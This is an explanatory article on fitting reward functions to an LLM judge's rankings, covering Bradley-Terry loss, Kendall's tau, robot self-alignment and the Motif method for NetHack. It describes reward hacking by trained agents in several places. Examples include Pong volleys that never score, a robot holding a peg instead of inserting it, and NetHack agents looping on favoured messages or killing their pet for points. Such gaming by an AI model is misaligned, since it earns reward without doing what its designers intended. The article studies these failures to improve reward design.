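# Training a learned reward on an LLM's rankings, and the inconsistencies that can follow

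## How a reward is learned from rankings

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but for most other tasks somebody has to design one. One alternative is to show recorded attempts at the task to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, ask it which attempts are better, and fit a reward function to its answers. This saves a great deal of labour because nobody has to write the reward or compare the attempts by hand. However, the LLM's answers can contradict each other, the fitted function can rank attempts differently from the LLM, and both can be wrong about the task.

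The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It starts out essentially random, so the temperature swings wildly, but over many attempts it settles on heating the room when it is cold. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for a little less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. When the policy is a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt, the whole answer usually counts as a single action, and the trajectory is the prompt and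 the answer.

### Why rewards are hard to write

The thermostat's reward fits on one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious formula over camera pixels and joint angles for whether the table is clean. An engineer can write a reward that roughly captures the task, but the policy then maximises this rough version and may earn high reward without doing what the engineer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

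Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that current algorithms struggle to learn when only the finished task is rewarded, because such rewards are rare. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards for progress along the way, but these can create shortcuts that the policy exploits.

Having an LLM write the formula doesn't remove the difficulty, because the numbers in it still have to be right. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) describes an LLM that wrote a reward for a four-legged robot doing a moonwalk and set the target height of the torso to 0.3 metres. When questioned, the LLM replied that the value was "arbitrary" and needed adjusting to the robot.

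Recognising the better of two attempts is usually much easier than writing a formula for the reward. A reward function ranks attempts by their returns. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car arrives safely (return 10), stays parked (0) or crashes (−50), so arriving safely ranks first and crashing ranks last. Learning from rankings reverses this process, starting from the order and looking for a reward function whose returns reproduce it.

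### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that this works for fairly complex behaviour. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and said which clip was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. A judgement about which behaviour is better is called a preference label. The learned reward is a neural network trained on these labels to score every moment of a clip, so that the clips people preferred tend to have higher total scores.

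What connects the numbers to the verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward that the network gives to behaviour A. The probability that the labeller picks A over B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The predicted probability that one option is ranked above another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

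At the start the network's numbers are arbitrary. For each labelled pair, the training program computes the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

and adjusts the network's parameters so that the average loss over all pairs falls. Suppose the network puts A ahead of B by 2. If the label agrees, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the label has B as the winner, the loss is −log 0.12, or about 2.13. The push on the gap between the two rewards is equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the actual winner (0.12 in the first case, 0.88 in the second), so pairs that the network has badly wrong change it most. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

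This procedure can still fit a reward when labels contradict each other. If a labeller picks A over B seven times out of ten, the loss is smallest when R(A) − R(B) equals log(7/3), about 0.85. If the split is five and five, the best gap is zero. A small gap can therefore mean either that A and B are close in quality or that the labeller is erratic.

Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Under the plain formula, a wrong verdict becomes almost impossible when the difference in reward is large, but people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. The correction keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

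*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four other assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single number captures them, only differences in that number matter, and the labels are independent. Real labels often violate these assumptions. For example, a labeller who sees one pair at a time can answer that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is called a preference cycle, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce all three answers.

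Labels can only cover behaviour that the policy has already shown, so the method runs in a loop. The policy produces trajectories, and a program cuts pairs of clips from them and sends the pairs to the labeller. The reward network then retrains on all the labels collected so far, and the policy trains on the updated reward. This leads the policy to new behaviour, which needs new labels. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every label at the beginning of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This happened because the network had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part.

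With the loop in place, 700 human labels per task were enough to nearly match training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agents learned substantially on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Another 900 labels, which took less than an hour of work, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that behaviour by hand.

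### AI judges, and why they rank

In 2017 the labellers were people. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model decide which of two answers was less harmful. They left the rest of the training pipeline unchanged. Labels, rankings or scores from an AI model are now called AI feedback, and the model that gives them is called the judge. Much of the change happened because AI labels are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of an AI label at less than a cent. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), Zhong, Shen and colleagues add that LLM verdicts now agree well with human ones, and that people find it hard to evaluate systems that outperform them.

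Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while the cheaper AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise largely averages out over many labels, but bias does not, so a reward that fits the labels well will also contain their bias.

A judge could simply give every attempt a mark out of ten, and the marks could serve as the reward. Zeng and colleagues prefer rankings because LLMs handle exact numbers poorly but are good at telling one text description from another. Christiano and colleagues had found something similar in people, who gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. There was a second advantage that had nothing to do with the labeller. Even when a program supplied perfect scores, on the simulated robot tasks it worked much better to train the network on comparisons, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. (On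 Atari neither approach was consistently ahead.)

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can tell when a chatbot makes appropriate use of what it knows about a user. It contains 403 matched pairs of answers, one appropriate and one flawed. When five judges scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 5, the appropriate answer got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% of pairs were ties. When the judges saw both answers together, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the scoring result only to about 81%, so the comparisons seem to bring out real differences that the coarse scores hide.

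But those pairs were constructed to have a right answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows what can happen without one. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked to choose, the same models still picked winners, but on questions where the scores were almost identical, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. Forcing a choice is therefore a good idea when one attempt is better, but when neither is, it produces labels that don't reflect a real difference in quality.

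A judge can also rank a whole list of attempts at once. A ranking of n attempts compares every pair in it, so four attempts give 6 pairs, nine give 36, and n give n(n−1)/2. OpenAI used lists of four to nine answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert explains that pairs from the same list overlap heavily, and that mixing them into the data as separate evidence made the learned reward overfit. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their loss. A single ranked list cannot contain a preference cycle, although a judge that ranks the same attempts twice may well produce two different lists.

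### The goal, the judge and the learned reward

The intended goal, the judge, and the learned reward each provide a ranking of any set of attempts. The policy trains only on the learned reward, and things can go wrong in three places between the goal and that reward.

The judge may be wrong about the goal. Zeng and colleagues assume that the LLM's ranking is consistent with that of a person pursuing the true goal, and the method depends heavily on this assumption because no human is in the loop. Because their LLM constantly misranked attempts that differed only by subtle numerical amounts, they model it as a noisy judge that favours a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × return). At β = 0 the judge chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes fully reliable. This model handles random slips reasonably well, but it can't account for a judge that steadily favours the wrong thing,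 such as longer answers, because it treats that judge as a reliable judge of a different goal.

The judge's verdicts may also be inconsistent. A verdict may change when the question is repeated or the two answers are swapped, or the verdicts may form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *PersEvalBench*, the judges changed their choice in nearly one pair in ten when the order of the answers was swapped. Unlike an error about the goal, this kind of inconsistency is easy to detect without knowing the right answer, by asking the judge again, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

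Finally, the learned reward may be an imperfect copy of the judge. There may be too few labels, the reward function may lack a feature that affects the judge's rankings, or the policy may produce behaviour that no label covers, as it did in Pong. Training makes this worse, because it pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward scores highest, including behaviour that the reward overrates. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a set of preference labels in half, fitted one reward to each half, and trained a chatbot on one of the two rewards. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward stopped carrying over to the other. Both rewards came from the same dataset, so the later gains mostly reflect errors specific to the reward used in training.

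### Counting inverted pairs

The simplest way to measure how far two rankings disagree is to count the inverted pairs, meaning the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Kendall's tau turns the count into a number between 1 and −1:

tau = 1 − 2 × (inverted pairs) / (all pairs)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0. Suppose the judge ranks five attempts A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The rankings disagree on the order of two of the ten pairs (A and B, D and E), so tau is 0.6.

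When rankings contain ties, the formula is adjusted to give tau-b. Let P be the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, Q the number of inverted pairs, X the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y the number tied only in the second. Then tau-b is (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), which equals the simple formula when there are no ties. Muslimani and colleagues use tau-b to compare a person's preferences with the order that a reward function implies. In their study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, access to this number led to a 41% higher success rate in picking a reward that trains good policies.

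*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five methods on three simulated tasks, using tau-b between each learned reward and the task's built-in reward. The results range from 0.26 to 0.72 on making a figure walk, from −0.01 to 0.63 on making a humanoid stand, and from 0.02 to 0.88 on making a cheetah-like robot run. Ignoring ties, even the best learned reward on each task inverts between 6% and 18% of pairs, and the worst results on the last two tasks are no better than guessing. The paper's own method ranked first on two tasks and fourth on the other.

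Even a high tau against the true reward does not guarantee good training. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024), a robotics paper, found that rewards with better agreement did not necessarily produce better policies. One possible reason is that rankings give only the order of the trajectories, while the expected return of a risky policy also depends on how far apart their returns are. Suppose the self-driving car follows a policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. With returns of 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing, its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats the return of 0 for staying parked. If the return for crashing is −500 instead, the order of the three trajectories is the same, so tau between the two rewards is 1, but the policy's expected return drops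 to −41 and staying parked becomes the better choice.

A more basic limit of tau between the judge and the learned reward is that it measures only how closely the reward copies the judge's ranking. In the example of the five attempts, the goal might imply the order B, C, A, E, D.

| Ranking | Order | Tau with the judge | Tau with the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 0.4 |
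| Learned reward | B, A, C, E, D | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Learned reward, refitted to match the judge | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 0.4 |

The judge ranks three pairs wrong. The learned reward ranks only one wrong, because its two errors in copying the judge happen to correct two of the judge's mistakes. Refitting the reward until it matches the judge perfectly brings those mistakes back and cuts its agreement with the goal by half.

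This example is contrived. When the judge is mostly right, removing the reward's errors in copying the judge should usually help. But once the copy is perfect, the reward ranks these attempts exactly as well as the judge does, and more fitting cannot improve it. Researchers can always compute agreement with the judge because they have both rankings. Measuring agreement with the goal requires outside evidence, such as a game's own score, a robot's success rate or a check by people. Only experiments can show whether the two kinds of agreement rise together.

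## A robot reward adjusted until it ranks attempts as the LLM does

Zeng and colleagues treat disagreement between the LLM judge and the learned reward as the error to remove. Their method has an LLM write a reward function for a robot task, then adjusts the numbers in it until the reward ranks a set of attempts in the same order as the LLM does. They call this self-alignment because both rankings come from the LLM, one directly and the other through the reward function it wrote.

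Zeng and Xu (2023) first presented the method in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, where they tested it on three simulated tasks (touching an object, grasping and lifting it, and pushing it to a target). The 2024 paper extends it to nine tasks in two simulators. The method takes its structure from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. An inner loop trains a policy on the current reward, and an outer loop adjusts the reward until the policy behaves like the expert. An LLM is bad at predicting low-level motor commands and the states they lead to, so it can't demonstrate a robot skill. But it can usually tell which attempt went better, so Zeng and Xu replaced the demonstrations with rankings.

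### Writing the reward

Zeng and Xu use four prompts to have the LLM write the reward code. First, it reads a list of the robot's operations and sensors and describes the skill in ordinary language. Second, it picks the sensor readings that matter and explains the choice. For touching a block, it keeps the positions of the robot's joints and of the block, and discards the speed of the joints. Third, it lists "Dos" and "Don'ts", which are observations that the reward should encourage and ones it should penalise. Finally, it turns all this into a Python function that computes a reward from the sensor readings.

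The result is a formula with a few weighted terms, such as one for approaching an object and one for grasping it. The LLM's numbers are often guesses, as with the torso height in the moonwalk, so self-alignment keeps the terms and adjusts the weights.

This learned reward is very different from the neural network that Christiano and colleagues trained on human labels. A network has to learn from the labels what matters in a task, which takes hundreds or thousands of them. Here the LLM has already chosen the reward's terms, so a few rankings can largely determine the handful of weights. But the reward can't express anything its terms leave out. If the LLM omits a term for tipping over a cup, no choice of weights will make the reward penalize it.

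A later paper, *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025), also tries to fix this part by changing the set of environment states that the reward uses. Its method keeps a table of how often and how successfully earlier rewards used each state, so the LLM can draw on the whole search history instead of only the latest exchange.

### One round of adjustment

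Each round starts by training the policy on the current reward. Zeng and Xu use DrQ-v2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Whenever the reward's weights change, the program recomputes the rewards for the stored experience, so old attempts remain usable.

The program then collects about ten attempts, some from the newest policy and others sampled from the store according to how much reward they earned. This probably helps keep both good and bad attempts in the set. The LLM ranks the attempts from text descriptions, and the program ranks them by the learned reward.

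Before ranking, the LLM groups attempts that went about equally well, and only pairs from different groups count. Ten attempts form 45 pairs. If the LLM sorts the attempts into groups of three, three and four, 12 pairs fall inside a group and the other 33 count. This precaution is sensible because judgments of near-ties are unstable.

The program next compares the two rankings and collects every pair of attempts that they put in opposite orders. It adds an equal number of randomly chosen pairs on which the rankings agree, because updating on the errors alone could undo what the reward already gets right. The update uses all these pairs, with the LLM's order as the correct answer.

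The update uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the extra factor β for the judge's reliability, to compute how probable the LLM's verdicts are under any given weights. Bayesian inference combines this with how plausible the weights were beforehand, and the result is a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior. Computing the posterior exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible weights, which is intractable. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids the sum because it only ever compares two settings at a time:

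1. Start from the current weights and propose a small random change.
2. Compute the ratio of the posterior at the new weights to the posterior at the old ones.
3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the new weights. If it is less than 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat.

When all weights are equally plausible beforehand and the random changes have no preferred direction, the ratio is exp(old loss − new loss), where the loss is the cross-entropy summed over the pairs. A change that raises the loss by 0.5 is therefore still accepted 61% of the time. Accepting some changes that raise the loss stops the search from getting stuck at the first setting that no small change can improve. At the end, Zeng and Xu replace the old weights with the new ones only if the inconsistency with the LLM has gone down.

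In the pushing task, the LLM's first reward gave a low weight of 2.0 to pushing the object and a high weight to reaching for it, so the robot could earn plenty of reward by touching the object without moving it. Because the LLM ranked attempts that moved the object above those that only touched it, the update raised the weight on pushing to 21.05.

### Many rewards fit the same ranking

In the peg-insertion task, a robot arm has to pick up a peg and put it into a hole. Zeng and colleagues print data from a set of attempts at this task, including five numbered 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The LLM ranked these 5, 4, 3, 1, 0, from best to worst. A reward simpler than the one in the paper is enough to see how much such a ranking can teach:

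reward = −(distance to the peg) − 5 × (distance from peg to hole) + c, if the robot has grasped the peg

The bonus c for grasping is the only adjustable weight. With c = 0.3, the reward puts 3 of the 10 pairs in the opposite order from the LLM, so tau is 0.4. For any c above about 0.851, the reward orders every pair as the LLM does, so tau is 1.

Changing the bonus c can only reorder a pair in which the robot grasped the peg in one attempt and not in the other. The three inverted pairs must all be such pairs. In each, the LLM prefers the attempt with the grasp, but the other attempt leads by more than 0.3 on the two distance terms. Once the bonus exceeds the largest such lead, about 0.851, every attempt with a grasp outranks every attempt without one, as in the LLM's ranking.

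So c = 1 and c = 100 fit the judge's rankings equally well, but they can train very different policies. Suppose the robot is holding the peg and can either stay still or carry it to the hole. Carrying it there would improve the distance terms by 1, but with probability p the robot drops the peg on the way, loses the bonus c and gains nothing. Carrying the peg therefore changes the expected reward by (1 − p) × 1 − p × c, which is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + c).

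| Bonus c | Inverted pairs | Tau with the LLM | Predicted probability of the LLM's verdict on the hardest pair | Highest risk of dropping the peg at which carrying it pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 3 of 10 | 0.4 | 37% | 77% |
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 0 of 10 | 1 | over 99.9% | 1% |

At c = 100, a policy that drops the peg one time in fifty earns more reward by grasping the peg and then staying still. The robot gets stuck halfway through the task, even though the reward ranks all five attempts exactly as the LLM judge does.

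Doubling every weight in the formula would change neither the ranking nor the best policy. The size of the grasping bonus relative to the weights on distance does matter, but the ranking gives only a lower limit for it. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of weights can fit a ranking equally well.

The Bradley-Terry loss, shown in the fourth column of the table for β = 1, does distinguish c = 1 from c = 100, but it favours c = 100, which is the wrong choice. When the LLM's verdicts all point the same way, the loss keeps falling as c grows, because a bigger gap raises the probability the formula assigns to those verdicts. The loss therefore treats unanimous verdicts as evidence of a huge difference, even though the LLM gave only an order and no indication that grasping was a hundred times more important than anything else.

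Self-alignment avoids this runaway growth because each update uses as many agreed pairs as inverted pairs. When no pairs are inverted, there are no data and the adjustment stops. The final value of c therefore depends on where the search started and how large its random steps were. A search that begins at 0.3 and takes small steps would probably stop soon after passing 0.851. If the LLM's first draft had c = 100, these five attempts would never change it.

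More attempts can narrow the range of c. The rankings can bring c down from 100 only if the LLM prefers some attempt without a grasp to one with a grasp, for example because the peg lies right beside the hole in the first and far from it in the second. If the policy never produces such a pair, or the LLM always ranks attempts with a grasp higher, the rankings set no upper limit on c.

### When the rankings agree and the robot still fails

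A policy trained with c = 100 might soon grasp the peg in every attempt and then hold still. The LLM would rank those attempts by how close the peg is to the hole, and so would the reward, since every attempt earns the same bonus. The first kind of update would then have nothing to correct, even though the robot has never inserted a peg.

Zeng and Xu use a second step when the two rankings match but the LLM finds no successful attempt. They ask the LLM what is blocking progress and which term of the reward is responsible, and the program then strengthens that reward or penalty. In the peg example, the LLM might answer that the robot holds the peg without moving it to the hole, and the program would increase the weight on the distance to the hole.

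This step requires more of the LLM than ranking does, because the LLM has to explain why the policy got stuck and choose which term to change. But it has much better information than when it wrote the first draft, because its input now includes what the robot actually does.

On their project page, Zeng, Mu and Shao follow the weights through one training run on PickCube, in which an arm has to pick up a cube and hold it at a target position:

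- By iteration 5 the arm has started to reach for the cube, and the weight on approaching it begins to level off.
- By iteration 12 the arm grasps the cube but carries it to random places. The weight on grasping now grows more slowly, while the weights on reaching the target and staying there grow faster.
- By iteration 23 the arm rushes to the target, and the cube slips out of its grip. The weights on approaching and grasping start to rise again, and the growth of the two target weights slows down.
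- By iteration 35 the arm brings the cube close to the target, though not exactly onto it. Only the two target weights are still rising, and they settle a few iterations later.

Iteration 23 resembles the trade-off in the peg example. Too much weight on the target makes risking the grip worthwhile, and the adjustment counteracts this once the cube starts slipping. Rankings collected at the start could not have revealed this, because the arm couldn't yet pick up the cube. However, the account covers a single run and doesn't separate the changes due to rankings from those due to failure analysis.

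### What the robots learned

The project page shows six of the nine tasks: picking up a cube, picking up a mug, inserting a peg, opening a cabinet drawer, opening a cabinet door and pushing a chair. For each task, Zeng and colleagues compare policies trained on three rewards: a reference reward they call the oracle, the LLM's first draft with fixed weights, and the self-aligned reward. They report that training converged faster and reached a higher final success rate with the self-aligned reward than with the fixed draft. In the earlier paper, Zeng and Xu likewise found that their learned rewards needed far fewer training steps than the baselines.

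These comparisons show that adjusting the weights helps, but the adjustment includes both the ranking update and the failure analysis. Zeng and colleagues separated the two with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The ranking update alone did no better than the fixed draft on the cabinet task and only a little better on the chair task. The gains on those tasks must have come mostly from the failure analysis, which takes over when no inverted pairs are left to remove.

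The ranking update had a lot of room to help on PickCube, where the fixed draft's success rate was only 0.01 ± 0.02. But all three preprint versions of the paper leave the other PickCube entries in the ablation table blank. On the other two tasks, matching the reward to the judge's rankings made little difference by itself.

There are at least two possible explanations. The first draft may have already ranked the attempts almost as the LLM did, leaving the update little to correct. Or the update may have removed many inverted pairs and found weights that fit the ranking but trained no better policy, as in the peg example. Measuring tau before and after each update, along with the success rate, would help distinguish these explanations. If tau was already close to 1, the update was unnecessary on these tasks. If tau rose a lot while success stayed flat, that would be evidence against using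 agreement with the LLM as the target.

### Other ways to use an LLM's reward code

Zeng and colleagues also compare their method, self-alignment, with Eureka, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 writes a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program, keeps the most successful one, asks GPT-4 for modified versions of it, and repeats the cycle. Self-alignment used significantly fewer GPT tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill an LLM's text). This makes sense because the LLM writes the program once and then mostly ranks short descriptions, while Eureka requests a new batch of programs in every cycle.

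The comparison of success rates is less informative, because Eureka's training runs were short. Eureka evaluates each reward by the policy it produces. A short run favours rewards that bring quick early progress, so Eureka could discard a reward that would have done better in a longer run. Longer runs would take more computing time but use hardly any more tokens, so the result on tokens is more reliable.

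The two methods also differ in when the reward changes. *Efficient Language-Instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* notes that Eureka keeps one reward function throughout a training run, and proposes evolving the reward and the policy together. Self-alignment already does this for the weights. This may help because, in the PickCube run, the weights that got the arm to grasp the cube differed from those that got it to the target.

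An LLM's reward code may not always need this much correction. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, had an LLM write reward code for 17 manipulation tasks, and on 13 of them the resulting policies did as well as or better than policies trained on code by human experts. The first draft here, which led to a 1% success rate on picking up a cube, was very weak by comparison. The size of the improvement from self-alignment therefore depends partly on the quality of the first draft, and a better prompt might achieve some of the same gains.

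### How much human work remains

Zeng and colleagues describe the method as learning rewards "in the absence of humans". This is accurate in the usual sense of human feedback, since no person labels attempts or tunes weights, but people still contribute in two places.

The first is the success rate, which the training program uses to decide when to update the reward. In a simulator, a programmer writes the rule that determines whether an attempt succeeded, for instance that the cube must be within a certain distance of the target. This rule is much easier to write than a full reward because it only has to recognise the finished task, not guide the robot towards it. But it provides information about the true goal that comes from neither the LLM nor the learned reward. If the rule were wrong or missing, the method might keep training on a bad reward or change a good one.

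This dependence is common in the field. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* makes it explicit with a step that reconciles the user's description of a task with success criteria defined by experts. The step is needed because the two don't always match.

The second contribution is the wording of the task. In one case the LLM treated "open the drawer" as a yes-or-no matter, so its ranking didn't properly reflect how far the drawer had moved. The ranking needs to capture that distance because early attempts may move the drawer only slightly, and the policy has to learn that this is progress. Zeng and colleagues fixed the wording by hand. Somebody had to notice that the rankings were unhelpful and work out why, because the method can't find such a problem by itself.

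Self-alignment replaces many small human judgements with a few larger ones. This still saves a lot of human effort, especially when the same success rule and task description can be reused for many training runs. That saving would be harder to achieve outside a simulator, where an engineer would have to supply sensors and software to measure the exact positions of the peg and the hole.

### Where the LLM's ranking goes wrong

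In the drawer example, the LLM misunderstood the task. It also made smaller, numerical errors, which Zeng and Xu saw when measurements differed by about 0.001, or a millimetre if the unit is metres. A difference that small hardly matters when a robot is learning to reach for a peg, but it may matter a great deal when the peg has to fit into a hole.

Errors of this kind probably become more common as training goes on. Early attempts are easy to rank because they range from missing the object completely to nearly finishing the task. Later, most attempts differ only slightly. Grouping similar attempts protects the reward from some bad rankings by discarding the comparisons between them, but this leaves no information for fine adjustments.

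The two rankings also measure different things. In Zeng and Xu's setup, the LLM ranks attempts by their final state, while the learned reward adds up the rewards from every state along the way. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the robot earns 1 point for each step with the peg at the hole. In attempt A, the peg is there from step 50 to step 99, and the robot drops it at step 100. In attempt B, the peg arrives at step 91 and stays to the end. The LLM compares only the last states and ranks B higher, but the reward gives A 50 points and B 10. Raising the weight on this term widens the gap. Unless another term separates the two attempts, the reward will rank them in the opposite order from the LLM whatever the weights are, and updates meant to correct the order may distort the other terms.

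Rankings based only on final states also leave out how the robot reached them. An attempt that slams the arm into the table can end in the same position as one that moves smoothly. The "Don'ts" in the reward code may penalise the collision, but the rankings provide no evidence about how large the penalty should be.

More recent models can handle both the arithmetic and whole trajectories, at least in a simple setting. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on Darkroom, a game in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns 1 point for every step on a goal square. The judge received the full list of positions in two trajectories and chose the better one. Four open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did poorly, mainly because they miscounted the visits to the goal. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 randomly sampled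 pairs correctly.

A sample response shows how this was possible. One trajectory had 68 visits to the goal in 100 steps and the other had 71. The model wrote a short Python program to count them, which was much easier than counting by reading. The two trajectories could well have ended on the same square, so a judge that saw only the final state might have had no basis for choosing between them. GPT-4.1 differs from the Qwen models in more than its access to code, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed. Still, programs count and compare numbers reliably, so a judge that can run code should also have little trouble with a difference of 0.001.

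The Darkroom prompt, however, gave the judge the goal's location, the scoring rules and a rule for choosing between trajectories that never reached the goal. The correct answer could be calculated from this information. Dong and colleagues therefore tested whether a judge can apply a known reward, whereas self-alignment needs a judge because nobody has written the reward down. Code would not have helped with the drawer, because the LLM had the measurements but misunderstood which ones mattered.

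## A NetHack reward learned from an LLM's preferences over game messages

Self-alignment queries the judge in every round of training. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead collected all the judge's answers first, fitted a reward to them, and then trained an agent on that reward without querying the judge again.

They tested the method, also called Motif, on NetHack, a computer game from 1987. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fighting monsters and collecting items, to fetch an amulet from the lowest level. If the character dies, the player starts again from the beginning. The NetHack Learning Environment, a research version of the game, adds tasks with rewards, such as raising the game's score or finding a particular character.

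### Labels from game messages

NetHack prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!". A judge that reads only text can use these messages as captions for the screens. Klissarov and colleagues recorded games by an existing agent at many stages of its training and sampled 500,000 pairs from about ten million recorded screens. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, then compared the two messages in each pair.

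The prompt instructed the model to recall its knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and pick the one more likely to indicate progress towards the goal. The model could also answer "None". One sentence instructed it to prefer players who raise their score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold or taking the stairs down.

The LLM judge is given two messages at a time, without the rest of the trajectory. In a sample answer, it preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone." The preference seems reasonable, but the LLM's explanation described the staircase as a way deeper into the dungeon, although the staircase in the message went up.

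### Fitting the reward and then changing it

The learned reward is a small neural network that reads a message letter by letter and outputs a number. Klissarov and colleagues train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, extended to cover "None". If P is the probability that the network gives to the first message beating the second, the loss for a pair is

- −log P if the judge prefers the first message,
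- −log(1 − P) if the judge prefers the second,
- −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P) if the judge has no preference.

The third expression is smallest, at 0.69, when both messages have the same reward and P = ½. It rises to about 1.13 if the network puts the two rewards 2 apart. A "None" label therefore trains the network to bring the two rewards closer together. Nothing did this in the peg example, so the loss kept favouring a larger bonus. Allowing "None" also avoids the noise that would come from forcing the LLM to choose between equally uninformative messages.

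Before the agent trains on the network's output, Klissarov and colleagues rescale it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then change it in two ways:

reward(message) = r(message) / N³ if r(message) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the rescaled output and N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game.

The threshold at the median reduces noise from the judge's mistakes, but it also removes the differences between rewards below it. The messages with the lowest rewards include some about kicking the player's kitten and attacking a peaceful character. After the threshold these messages get a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid those actions beyond the lost time.

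Dividing by N³ discourages repetition. The message "The door opens." has one of the highest rewards, and without the division an agent could collect it repeatedly at the same door. With the division, the agent gets an eighth of the first reward the second time the message appears and a twenty-seventh the third time. Even if the message repeated forever, the rewards would total only about 1.2 times the first.

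When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division, training on the score task failed for a slightly different reason. The judge favoured messages about weapons and armour. That preference would suit a human player, but the agent had no actions for using these objects and kept seeking them out in endless loops. The division helped because it reduced the reward for any message the agent had already seen many times, whether or not the judge favoured it.

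### Beating the score without training on it

An agent trained only on the learned reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Training on a weighted sum of the two rewards worked even better.

The agents also played differently. The one trained on the score rushed downwards, because new levels and their gold bring points, and it met monsters it was too weak to fight. The one trained on the learned reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Killing the player's own pet earns points, but few human players would do it. The agent trained on the score did so in 99% of games, compared with 33% for the agent trained on the learned reward, though the latter figure varied a lot between training runs.

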